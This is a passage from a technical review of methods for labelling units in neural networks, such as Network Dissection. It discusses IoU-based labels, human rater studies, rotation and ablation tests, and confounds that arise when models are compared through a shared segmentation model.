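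There is some evidence that the formulas describe the units. The ResNet-18 classified images more accurately when units with a high IoU were active, and this correlation grew with formula length, although it reached only 0.31. Mu and Andreas also tested the formulas in a way that IoU can't, by using them to design images that fool the network, though these are selected examples. A unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole", and when they made the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". Several other networks made the same mistake, so the cause may be a pattern in the training photographs rather than this particular unit. Placing an igloo in a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", as the formula for another unit suggested, and this didn't happen in all the other networks.

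### Units that respond to what is missing

Although the NOT terms failed their test, some units are less active when a certain concept is present. Hesse and colleagues say a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. A negative connection in the network can cause this. For example, a unit might receive a positive signal from a detector of dog fur and a negative one from a detector of a particular breed's snout. It would then be most active on fur without that snout.

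To find such cases, Hesse and colleagues looked for the patches that activate each unit least and pasted them into the 100 images that activate it most. The table gives the average activation in the last layer before the classifier:

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

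The least activating patches removed more than two thirds of the activation in both networks, even though they covered only a corner of the image. In many units, the suppressing patches seemed to come from classes similar to the one the unit supports. For example, patches of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, suppress a unit that is important for recognising border collies. This observation comes from looking at examples, so we don't know how common the pattern is.

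An overlap score can't detect suppression. A unit that Leonbergers suppress has an IoU of about zero with "Leonberger", and so does a unit that they don't affect. The label "border collie" could be correct for the suppressed unit and still leave out the effect of Leonbergers on it.

Hesse and colleagues also give an example of how overlooking absence can matter in practice. They trained a skin lesion classifier on images where all the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, had a colourful patch beside them. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. But when they put the patches on the malignant images instead, the network correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions, because it still counted a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Correcting for both the patch's presence and its absence raised this to 43%.

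### How mixed are single units?

Much of this work assumes that units often combine unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units packs several unrelated ones into the same unit. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this is mostly wrong for both vision and language models.

The vision evidence comes from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the architecture with the horse-and-dog unit. When researchers first studied it, almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. Units in smaller versions covered broader concepts but didn't mix unrelated things. For example, a smaller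 network had one unit for many kinds of car where a larger network has several.

If this is right, the horse-and-dog unit may respond to four-legged animals and look mixed only because the label has to be "horse" or "dog". Counts of polysemantic units have the same problem. Mu and Andreas counted "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as one concept because they noticed the vertical rails. Someone who missed the rails would have called the unit polysemantic, and a determined reader could probably find a common theme in almost any list. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that such counts depend on what we regard as one thing and how far we look into weak activations.

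The other recent evidence comes from language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units in Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), calls such units sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's units form as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a layer's activity into simpler parts.

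Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One unit in a Llama model is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the unit makes the word "John" more likely in both cases.

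*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes that language models are easy to read. It measures how many units 23 models need for each token, or piece of text, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their units but more units in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a reader has more units to follow even if each one is simple.

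The language results may not hold for image classifiers or generators, but the distinction between inputs and outputs still applies. A unit in a scene classifier that fires on horses and dogs might have the same effect in both cases, such as making the network more likely to answer "farm". It would then have two labels by overlap but only one function. A useful test of Cammarata's argument for vision networks would be to compare how many units have two unrelated concepts above the cut-off in the original InceptionV1 and in the improved one.

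## Tests of the labels by human raters, rotation and ablation

An overlap score doesn't measure whether people would accept a unit's label, or whether the network uses the unit for that concept. Researchers have studied the first by asking people to rate labels, and the second by switching units on and off. They have also mixed the units of a layer together to check whether single units are the right things to label.

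### What raters accepted

In 2017, Bau and colleagues had raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge labels for units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. For each unit, the raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. The phrase was either the automatic label or a description that a person had written for an earlier study.

The results cover only the units that Bau and colleagues call interpretable, meaning those for which raters had already accepted a human's description. A second group of raters then judged the same descriptions.

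| AlexNet layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The second group rejected between 9% and 24% of the descriptions that the first accepted, so even a perfect label would probably not score 100%. It accepted automatic labels 78% as often as human ones in the fifth layer, but only 45% as often in the first layer, where Broden has few suitable words.

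This choice of units favours the human descriptions, because it leaves out units with a good automatic label and a poor human description. But the percentages also overstate how much of the whole layer has a confirmed label. In the fifth layer, raters confirmed the automatic label for 71% of 194 units, which is about 138 units, or about 54% of the layer's 256.

For *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues first asked between five and nine workers to describe each of the 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator in one or two words of their own. For 201 units, at least half of the workers gave the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these units a label above the cut-off, and 104 of those labels matched the workers' word. In a second round, most raters accepted 149 of the 154 automatic labels and all 201 human ones.

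The 149 accepted labels are 97% of the 154 that the method produced, but only 74% of the 201 units that people could name. The second figure is close to the 71% for AlexNet's fifth layer. Neither figure covers the 311 units for which people didn't agree on a word. The method may also have given confident labels to some of these units, but the second round didn't test them. The accuracy of all the labels in the layer could therefore be well below 97%.

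Raters were also lenient, accepting 45 of the 50 automatic labels that differed from the human word. Bau and colleagues describe most of the differences as slight shifts in specificity, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". Another of their examples is "curtain" for "window", which are different objects that often appear together. If raters accept both words for the same unit, their ratings can't show which one is right.

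### Why top images can't expose a label that is too general

Both studies showed raters only the images that activate a unit most. Suppose a unit fires only on Dalmatians, so all 15 of its top images show Dalmatians. A careful rater would accept "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal", because all three describe every image. The top images include no horses, so the rater can't see that the unit doesn't fire on them and that "animal" is therefore too general.

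If every image that shows concept A also shows concept B, at least as many of the top images show B as show A. A more general label therefore never does worse on this test, so a labelling method could get high ratings by choosing vague words.

The test can also pass a label that is too specific. If a unit responds strongly to Dalmatians and moderately to all other dogs, its top images may all show Dalmatians. Raters would accept "Dalmatian" even though it leaves out most of the unit's activity.

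*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports a study of 200 random units in each of five layers of two networks. Three raters scored each unit's label on a five-point scale. On average, they agreed with the labels, most strongly for units in very early and very late layers. But they saw only the 10 images that activated each unit most, so a label that was too general could still score well, and adding more raters would not fix this.

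### Raters and the whole range of activity

*Beyond Top Activations*, published in its final form in 2026, instead shows raters a label and 15 images and has them select the images that show the concept. The score is the correlation between their answers and the unit's activation. A label that is too general now scores lower, because raters select images on which the unit is inactive. A label that is too specific also scores lower, because the unit is active on images they don't select.

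Labelling all 50,000 images for one unit and one label would cost about $600. The study therefore uses the importance sampling described earlier, guided by SigLIP, an image-text model that predicts which images show the concept. The final version of the paper reports that this reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, down from the factor of 30 reported in the first version.

Raters also make mistakes, and about 23% of their judgements were wrong. If a concept appears in one of every 1,000 images, a rater with this error rate would wrongly select about 230 of the other 999 and might miss the one that shows the concept. The study collects three ratings per image and uses Bayes' rule to combine them with a prior estimate, which can come from SigLIP. Together, the two techniques cut the cost by a factor of about 40.

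Human raters never judged Network Dissection in this study. An automated comparison, with SigLIP in place of the raters, selected the five best methods, and Network Dissection came seventh of eight on both networks. The table gives the average correlation between a label and the unit's activation:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, labels chosen with SigLIP | 0.241 | 0.297 |
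| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| INVERT (the AUC method described earlier) | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| Linear Explanations, labels chosen with class names | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |

Linear Explanations normally describes a unit with a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but here each method could use only one concept. Linear Explanations again did best in the human study, which covered 100 units in each network, but its average correlation was only about 0.2. The presence of the labelled concept therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation (0.2 squared is 0.04). For Network Dissection on ResNet-50, the correlation from the automated evaluation corresponds to 1.5% of the variation.

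The comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, and in the first version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) suggest that Broden lacks the animal species needed to describe units in the networks' later layers. They think the method might do better on early layers or on networks trained on scenes.

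The result for ViT-B/16 is especially hard to interpret because the units in the chosen layer give only one relevant value per image. Oikarinen and colleagues copied this value to every position to make an activation map, so the activation mask covers either the whole image or none of it. This removes the location information that Network Dissection relies on and favours concepts that fill the whole image.

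Linear Explanations also had an advantage in the automated comparison, because SigLIP both chose its labels and scored them. This can't fully explain its lead, since it still came first with human raters when Oikarinen and colleagues left SigLIP's guesses out of the combined ratings. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, which introduced the method, also found that existing labels, including those from Network Dissection, predicted activations poorly.

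These results are compatible with the high acceptance rates in the earlier studies, because a label can describe a unit's top 15 images well and still be of little use for predicting how active the unit will be on an ordinary photograph.

### Mixing the units of a layer

Even if people accept a unit's label, an arbitrary combination of units might match a concept just as well. At each position of an image, the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer give 256 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per unit. Perhaps almost any direction in this space would match some concept, and researchers find concepts in single units only because that is where they look. Alternatively, training may have aligned concepts with the axes.

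Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by rotating the space at random. If $a$ is the list of 256 activations at one position and $Q$ is a random rotation matrix, the new activations are

$$r = Qa, \qquad r_j = \sum_{k=1}^{256} Q_{jk}\, a_k$$

Each new unit is a weighted sum of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying $r$ by the transpose $Q^{T}$ gives back $a$. A network that applies $Q^{T}$ to $r$ and then continues as before would classify every image exactly as the original does.

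Bau and colleagues labelled the rotated units with Network Dissection and found 80% fewer unique detectors than among the original units. With partial rotations, the count fell more as the rotation increased. This is evidence against the idea that most directions match a concept equally well.

The size of the weights explains why the labels disappear. The squares of the 256 weights in a mixture add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16. Suppose an old unit's activation on trees is 5 standard deviations above its average. If all units vary by about the same amount, this raises a typical mixture's activation by only about 0.3 standard deviations. The other 255 units then largely determine where the mixture is most active.

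The test is a useful check on the long list of concepts. With 1,197 candidates, a unit might reach the 0.04 cut-off just because the method tries so many words. But the method tries the same words on the mixtures, and far fewer concepts find a match. Most of the unique detectors in the original layer therefore reflect something about the units themselves. (Part of the drop may have another cause. Averaging many units tends to spread activity more evenly, which could lower the overlap with any compact object.)

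The result is much weaker evidence about any particular label. A unit that responds to horizontal lines but gets the label "crosswalk" would probably lose that label after rotation, just as a real crosswalk detector would. The 20% of unique detectors that remain after rotation isn't an error rate either, since some mixtures of units may match a concept well. Because the original and rotated layers support exactly the same classifications, the test can't show that the network needs units that match concepts. Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is separate from a network's ability to classify.

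*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the drop. Many networks apply an activation function called ReLU to each unit, replacing negative values with zero. For example, two units might have the values (3, −3) on one image and (3, −1) on another. After ReLU, both pairs become (3, 0), so later layers receive the same values from these units for both images. If we rotate the pairs by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, they become about (4.2, 0) and (2.8, 1.4), and remain different after ReLU. No adjustment to the next layer could make the rotated network equivalent to the original.

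Godfrey and colleagues prove that when an invertible linear change is applied to the units before a ReLU, the next layer can undo it only if the change reorders the units, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both. ReLU therefore gives the individual units a special role. Without an activation function, the next layer could undo any invertible linear mixture of the units, so there would be less reason for concepts to line up with single units.

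Researchers applied Network Dissection to rotated layers of three networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the share of units with a label fell as the rotation increased. It didn't fall in a modified ResNet-50 or a ConvNeXt model, neither of which had an activation function at the output of the block tested. A label in such a layer may still correctly describe what activates the unit, but a random mixture of units would be just as likely to get a label.

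This matters for applying Network Dissection to newer architectures. ConvNeXt also had the least stable labels of any network in the bootstrap experiment by Yan and colleagues. The two findings may have the same cause, but no one seems to have tested this on the same layer.

### Switching off units in a classifier

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues switched off the 512 units one at a time in the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 scene classifier, without retraining it. They ranked the units by how much removing each one harmed the recognition of ski resorts in the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on new images.

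| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" against all other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for "ski resort" | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column is balanced accuracy, so guessing would give 50%. If the network almost never labels another scene as a ski resort, it recognised about 63% of ski resorts before the removal and 7% afterwards. Removing only the top four units lowered the balanced accuracy to 64.0%, which means the network recognised about 28% of ski resorts on the same assumption.

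The damage was also specific to the class, since accuracy over all scenes hardly changed when the top 20 units were removed. Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for every class and found similar results. On average, balanced accuracy for a class fell to 53.0% when its top 20 units were removed, but fell by only 3.6 percentage points when the other 492 were removed instead.

These results show that the network relies on a small group of units for each scene, but they test the labels only indirectly. Bau and colleagues chose the units by their importance for recognising ski resorts and looked at the labels afterwards. The top four labels (snow, mountain, house and tree) suit the scene, which supports them to some extent. But any unit that helps to recognise ski resorts must usually be active on pictures of them, so it would probably get a suitable label even if it responded to something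 else in those pictures.

A more direct experiment would choose the units by label. For example, we could remove every unit labelled "snow" and see whether the network gets worse at snowy scenes but not at others. We could then compare the effect with that of removing the same number of equally active units that have other labels.

Across the whole layer, units that were among the four most important for many scene classes tended to have a higher IoU with their labelled concept than units that mattered to one class or none. The best-labelled units are therefore often ones the network uses, but this doesn't show that it uses them for the concept in the label.

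Freiesleben is less impressed by an earlier ablation study by Zhou and co-workers (2018). By his account, removing units had little effect on overall accuracy and lowered accuracy on individual classes by about 8% on average, with a drop of 50% in one extreme case. He points out that as many as 37 units in a ResNet match "airplane", and infers that removing all of them would probably only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes.

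The ski-resort result shows why this inference is uncertain. Several units can serve the same function, so removing all of them may do much more harm than we would expect from removing them one at a time. But Bau and colleagues picked the 20 units whose removal did the most harm, and removing a group picked by label might do less. Finding out would require removing all 37 airplane units together.

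### Removing and adding objects in a generator

Experiments on image generators come closer to testing the labels themselves. Bau and colleagues took a GAN that generates pictures of churches, ranked the 512 units in one layer by their IoU with "tree", and removed the top 20. Across 10,000 generated pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, while buildings and other objects stayed the same. Where a tree had hidden part of a church, the new picture showed walls and windows.

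Here the label came first and led to a prediction that could have failed. If the units had only been active near trees, without helping to draw them, the trees should have stayed. The test is weaker because the same segmentation model chose the units and counted the tree pixels, so a consistent error in how it labels trees would affect both steps.

The experiment also supports the label of the group more than the labels of individual units. Ablating the 20 units together removed about half of the tree pixels, an average of 2.7 percentage points per unit, and some units may have contributed nothing. Other units must also help to draw trees, or later layers must restore some of the trees.

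Overlap isn't the best guide to which units these are. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues searched directly for the units with the largest effect. They defined the average causal effect of a set of units $U$ on a concept $c$ as

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

Here $x_{\text{on}}$ and $x_{\text{off}}$ are the pictures with the units forced on and off, and $s_c$ marks the pixels that show the concept. Removing units chosen this way reduced trees more than removing the same number of units with the highest IoU. Some units with a lower IoU therefore affect trees more than some with a higher IoU.

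A single unit can also match an object that the generator can draw without it. In the kitchen generator, the peak activation of a unit labelled "window" predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture will contain a large window, but the generator often produces large windows when this unit isn't active.

Bau and colleagues also tested units by forcing them on. When they activated the 20 units with the highest IoU for "door" at one place in a church picture, a door often appeared there, in a size and style that suited the building. This worked best on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and almost never worked in the sky or on a tree. The units therefore help produce doors, but whether one appears also depends on the rest of the picture.

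The effect of removing units also depends on the scene. In a generator of conference room images, removing 20 units erased most people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or fewer. Bau and colleagues had chosen these units for their effect on each object, so poor labels can't explain why the tables and chairs remained. They suggest that chairs are hard to remove because the generator has learned that a conference room always has them. A small effect from ablation therefore doesn't show that a unit's label is wrong.

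One experiment in *GAN Dissection* does not use the segmentation model. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that activated each unit most and picked 20 units whose pictures had visible flaws. They removed these units and measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower for more realistic sets.

| Units removed | Fréchet Inception Distance | Raters who found the new picture more realistic |
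|---|---|---|
| none | 43.16 | – |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |
| 20 "artifact" units | 27.14 | 72.4% |

People chose the label and other people judged the outcome, so the result doesn't depend on how a segmentation model divides up the picture. The random removals provide a control that the tree experiment lacks. "Artifact" is not the kind of concept Network Dissection tests for, but the result shows that a label based on top-activating pictures can correctly predict what a group of units does.

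### Do the units play the concept's role?

Freiesleben sets out two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must take away or change the concept's role in the network's output. He argues that Network Dissection by itself addresses only the first condition, and does so weakly. He would accept that a network represents human concepts in single units if someone showed that its units meet both conditions.

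The tree units in the church generator come closest to meeting Freiesleben's challenge. They overlap with trees, and turning them off removes about half of the tree pixels and little else. Freiesleben calls *GAN Dissection* a "strong step in the right direction" because it studies what happens when researchers manipulate units. He also accepts that models usually represent concepts only approximately, so the units could still represent trees even though removing them doesn't remove every tree pixel. But this evidence is for a group of 20 units, and his challenge is about individual units.

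Single-unit ablation may be too strict a test. Suppose ten units all detect trees and the network adds up their outputs. Removing any one would change little, which would wrongly suggest that none of them represents trees. Removing every unit with the same label is a better test in this case, but a large effect would show only that the set as a whole represents trees, not which of its units are labeled correctly.

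For the scene classifier, the evidence is weaker on the second condition. The ablations measured the effect on scenes such as ski resorts, not on concepts such as snow or trees. To meet Freiesleben's demand, researchers would have to show that removing the tree units changes how trees in particular affect the classification. They could compare photographs of the same place with and without trees, before and after removing the units.

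In an adversarial attack, Bau and colleagues changed a ski-resort photograph in ways too small to see but sufficient to make the classifier answer "bedroom". The units for snow, mountain, house and tree became less active, while units labelled bed, head and sofa became more active in places where there were no such objects. On this picture, the bed unit no longer meets the first condition, but it may still meet the second, because its activity accompanies the answer "bedroom". The experiment doesn't show how much that unit contributed to the answer, but it suggests that a unit can have the role of "bed" in the network even when its label is a poor guide to what is in the picture.

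Freiesleben also cites work by Leavitt and Morcos on whether selective units benefit networks. They added a term to the training objective that made units more or less selective for particular classes. Making units less selective could raise image classification accuracy above that of ordinary networks, while making them more selective lowered it. In a follow-up study, less selective networks coped better with natural changes to the images, and more selective ones better resisted some adversarial attacks.

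These experiments show that a network doesn't need highly selective units to perform well, which agrees with the rotation test. They concern selectivity for the classes a network is trained to recognise, so they don't directly apply to a tree unit in a network trained to classify scenes. They also compare networks trained in different ways, and a network that could have been trained to perform well without tree units may still rely on the ones it has.

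## When two models share labels because they share a labelling tool

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used one segmentation model to supply the concept masks for both an image classifier and an image generator. If both networks appear to contain tree units, some of that agreement may come from the segmentation model and its list of words. The study concludes that both networks learned the concept from their training images.

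### What the 2020 comparison counted

Bau and colleagues compared the VGG-16 scene classifier with a Progressive GAN, a type of generator that learns to make small pictures before larger ones. This GAN was trained on 2.21 million photographs of kitchens. The researchers used the same activation threshold and detector cut-off for both networks. The probing images differed because the generator's units could only be scored on the kitchens it made, while the classifier was given photographs of all 365 kinds of scene.

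| Category | Classifier, last convolutional layer: concepts matched | Generator, fifth layer: units with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 51 | 19 |
| Parts | 22 | 41 |
| Materials | 12 | 1 |
| Colours | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 93 | 67 |

The first column counts concepts and the second counts units, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Each unit gets only one label, so the classifier needs at least 93 labelled units to match 93 concepts. The generator's 67 units match at most 67 concepts, and probably fewer, since many units match "oven" and "chair". The classifier therefore matches more objects, but we can't tell which network matches more parts, because the 41 part units might cover 41 concepts or only 15.

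Both layers have 512 units, but 445 of the generator's units have no label above the cut-off. Any agreement between the two networks' labels therefore concerns only the other 67.

The totals also don't show how many labels the networks share. The tree units that Bau and colleagues describe in most detail belong to another generator, trained on photographs of churches.

### The segmentation model and its errors

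The shared tool is a network called Unified Perceptual Parsing, trained on the scene photographs in ADE20K. It marks objects, parts and materials, and a separate rule turns pixel values into colour names. Bau and colleagues give the network's average IoU for its three categories. The last column below is a rough guide to what these scores mean, assuming that the network marks the right number of pixels for a concept, though not always the right ones.

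| Category | Mean IoU | Marked pixels that really show the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23.4% | 38% |
| Parts | 28.8% | 45% |
| Materials | 54.2% | 70% |

A mean IoU usually gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, so the model probably scores higher than its mean on common objects such as beds and cabinets. But the errors are large enough to affect labels. Even a unit that fired on exactly the right pixels for a class that the model segments with average accuracy would have an IoU of only about 0.23 with the model's mask.

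Errors can also give the same label to units that respond to different things. Suppose that 40% of the pixels the segmentation model marks as "painting" are paintings, 30% are mirrors and 30% are television screens. A classifier unit fires on exactly those mirrors, and a generator unit fires on exactly those screens. Each has an IoU of 0.30 with "painting", about as high as the best examples in the literature, so both count as painting units even though neither fires on paintings.

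Two units can also respond to the same concept but share the wrong label. If the segmentation model marks all window blinds as "curtain", two units that respond to blinds will both get the label "curtain".

*GAN Dissection* describes a case where the errors were easy to see. Bau and colleagues labelled the units of an older generator that was trained on bedrooms and often produced distorted pictures. The distortions caused segmentation errors, and some units got labels such as "sky", "ground" and "building". A scene classifier would plausibly have units for all three, so comparing the two models' labels would have shown shared concepts that had nothing to do with bedrooms.

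To remove these labels, Bau and colleagues filtered out units tied to unrealistic images. For each unit, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance to measure how far the images that activated it most were from real photographs. Leaving out every unit with a distance of 55 or more eliminated the three labels.

This filter is useful but incomplete. On another generator, the 20 units with the worst scores on a similar measure included only 10 of the 20 that people had flagged for visible flaws. The bedroom errors were also unusually easy to notice, because people don't expect sky in a bedroom. If the segmentation model had mistaken a distorted wall for a curtain, the label would have looked plausible.

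The same problem complicates comparisons between generators. In *GAN Dissection*, one change to the training of a Progressive GAN made its pictures more realistic and increased the number of object, part and material types with a matching unit by more than 40%. Bau and colleagues interpret this as a greater diversity of concepts in the network. But a segmentation model finds more objects in realistic pictures, so the number could rise even if the units had hardly changed. They also found that more units match objects as a bedroom generator is trained, but the early pictures are low-resolution and harder to segment.

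### How many shared labels to expect by chance

Even without errors, a short list of words makes agreement likely. The segmentation model recognises 335 object classes. If the classifier matched 51 of these at random and the generator matched 19, the expected number of shared classes would be

$$\frac{51 \times 19}{335} \approx 2.9$$

However, not all 335 classes can realistically become labels. With the top 1% threshold, a concept must cover more than 0.04% and less than 25% of the pixels to reach the cut-off, and many objects cover less than 0.04%. If only $N$ classes are common enough to become labels, the expected overlap is $51 \times 19 / N$.

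| Classes that can become labels | Expected number of shared classes |
|---|---|
| 335 | 2.9 |
| 84 (a quarter of the list) | 11.5 |
| 60 | 16.2 |

The figure of 60 is illustrative. The middle row uses Freiesleben's observation that only about a quarter of the 2017 vocabulary matched any unit in ResNet. With 60 possible classes, the two networks would have to share at least 10, because 51 and 19 add up to 70. If they shared 14, this would look like strong evidence of a common way of seeing if the overlap expected by chance were 2.9, but it would be slightly below chance if the expected overlap were 16.2.

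Treating the generator's 19 object units as 19 classes is also a simplification. If they covered only 10 classes, the expected overlap would be 1.5 classes out of 335 possible classes, or 8.5 out of 60.

Some concepts are assigned to far more units than others. In one layer of the living-room generator, Bau and colleagues found 65 sofa units among 512. The generator may need many units to draw sofas, but sofas also appear in most of its pictures, so they have many chances to overlap with any unit's activations.

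Units are also more likely to match an object that always appears in the same place. Suppose ceilings fill 80% of the top tenth of a set of pictures and appear nowhere else. A unit that is active on 1% of the pixels, at random positions within that top tenth, has an IoU of about 0.10 with "ceiling". This is well above the cut-off, although the unit responds only to height in the picture. A similar effect may explain why almost no units in the first convolutional layer of the living-room generator matched an object, except for two that tended to fire near the ceiling.

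The shared settings can also hide agreement. If cabinets cover 30% of the pixels in generated kitchens but only 1% in photographs of many kinds of scene, a unit that detects cabinets perfectly could get the cabinet label in the classifier but not in the generator, because its IoU there could be at most 0.033.

### Same label, different behaviour

Suppose two units are both labelled "tree" and the segmentation model has made no mistakes. The first unit fires on one tenth of all tree pixels, perhaps on trunks, and the second fires on a different tenth, perhaps on the edges of leaves. Neither fires on anything else. Each unit has an IoU of 0.1 with "tree", but their IoU with each other is 0.

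There is a general rule for how much overlap two labels guarantee. The quantity 1 − IoU behaves like a distance, so going from one mask to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. For two units $A$ and $B$ and a concept $C$, measured on the same images, this gives

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) \ge \mathrm{IoU}(A,C) + \mathrm{IoU}(B,C) - 1$$

The right-hand side is above zero only if the two scores add up to more than 1, so two units with the same score would each need more than 0.5 for their shared label to guarantee that they ever fire in the same place. The table unit in *GAN Dissection* scores 0.34, well below this. The rule applies to the segmentation model too. Its masks have an average IoU of 0.234 with real objects, so a unit would need an IoU above 0.766 with the masks to guarantee any overlap with the objects.

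This is a worst case, and most pairs of tree units probably overlap to some extent. But Zhou and colleagues compared units with the same label, such as "bus" or "airplane", in five architectures trained on scenes, and found that what the units respond to looks different between networks and even within one network.

Two networks can also do the same thing overall but have few labels in common. The rotated AlexNet classifies every image the same way as the original but has far fewer unique detectors.

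A low IoU score also means something different for a generator, whose units act before the picture exists. IoU counts a tree unit firing where there is no tree the same way in both kinds of model. In a classifier this is something like a false alarm, but in a generator the later layers may have drawn something else there.

### Similar counts in retrained networks

The 2017 study has a simpler case of agreement, between networks with the same architecture and task. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet on scenes several times from different random starting weights. The three repeats had nearly the same accuracy, about 50.0%, and all the networks had similar numbers of labelled units and unique concepts. Bau and colleagues say this matches earlier observations of convergent learning, the tendency of separately trained networks to learn some of the same things.

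Two networks can have the same number of detectors but detect different concepts. One might have units for beds, cars and water, and the other for lamps, buses and grass.

We should also expect similar counts even if training depends partly on chance. Suppose each of the 256 units in a layer independently has a 40% chance of ending up with a label. Networks would then average about 102 labelled units, with a standard deviation of about 8. Any two networks would usually have fairly similar totals, because random differences between units mostly cancel out.

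Following the same units over time is more informative. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on scenes, a process called fine-tuning. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 had the same label at the end. When they fine-tuned a scene-trained network on ImageNet, 135 did.

This is far more agreement than chance would give. If labels were spread evenly and at random over 60 words, only about 4 of the 256 units would keep theirs. The chance figure would be higher if a few words were very common, but still well below half. So the labels reflect something lasting about the units, not just the word list. The fine-tuned network began with the original's weights, though, so this result doesn't show that separately trained networks would agree as well.

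The units that changed their label in the first experiment are interesting too. Zhou and colleagues sorted these 117 units by what the old and new concepts had in common:

| What the two concepts share | Units |
|---|---|
| shape | 47 |
| texture | 31 |
| colour | 18 |
| kind of object | 13 |
| no clear similarity | 8 |

A unit that first responded to white dogs ended up with the label "waterfall", and two other dog units became a horse unit and a cow unit. A unit could respond to much the same white texture before and after its label changed, but someone who compared only the labels would conclude that these units had changed completely.

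### Why the comparison still needs a common tool

Labelling each model with a different tool doesn't avoid these problems. Yan and colleagues labelled the same ResNet-50 with Network Dissection and with CLIP-Dissect. Network Dissection tended to give concrete words, while CLIP-Dissect gave more abstract ones, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". If they had labelled two identical networks, one with each tool, the networks would have looked quite different. Bau and colleagues are right to want a score that is comparable across networks, which requires the same vocabulary and the same source of masks.

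Using the same labelling tool also doesn't make units match concepts well, as the drop after rotation and several networks in Bau and colleagues' 2017 study show. Adding batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced its number of detectors. Training without dropout, which randomly switches off units, led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving image puzzles, also had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

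All these networks had the same probing images, vocabulary and settings, so the differences in labels must come from the networks. A difference is better evidence about the networks than an agreement, because a shared tool can give different units the same label but has no obvious way of giving identical units different labels.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports a difference of this kind. It labels units by comparing them with text descriptions such as "an image of a close-up of" a concept, groups the labels into broader categories, and compares the share of units in each category across models. VGG-16 has more high-level concepts than the smaller VGG-13. Grouping makes the comparison less sensitive to wrong labels, since confusing "horse" with "cow" doesn't change the category. But it would make agreement between models even less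 informative, because two models could have the same share of animal units with no animal labels in common.

This defence is weaker for the classifier and the generator, because their probing images were different. Bau and colleagues found stoves and cabinets among the labels for a kitchen generator, and people's heads and bodies among those for a conference-room generator. A segmentation model can't find a stove in a picture of a conference room, so the label lists would differ even if the units did not, though the units may well differ in this way too.

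### Controls that could separate the explanations

One control is to label both networks again with a second segmentation model and check which pairs of units still share a label, even if the label itself has changed. If a classifier unit and a generator unit both go from "cdplayer" to "videoplayer", they still agree. If one becomes "videoplayer" and the other "oven", the original agreement probably came from the first segmentation model's errors.

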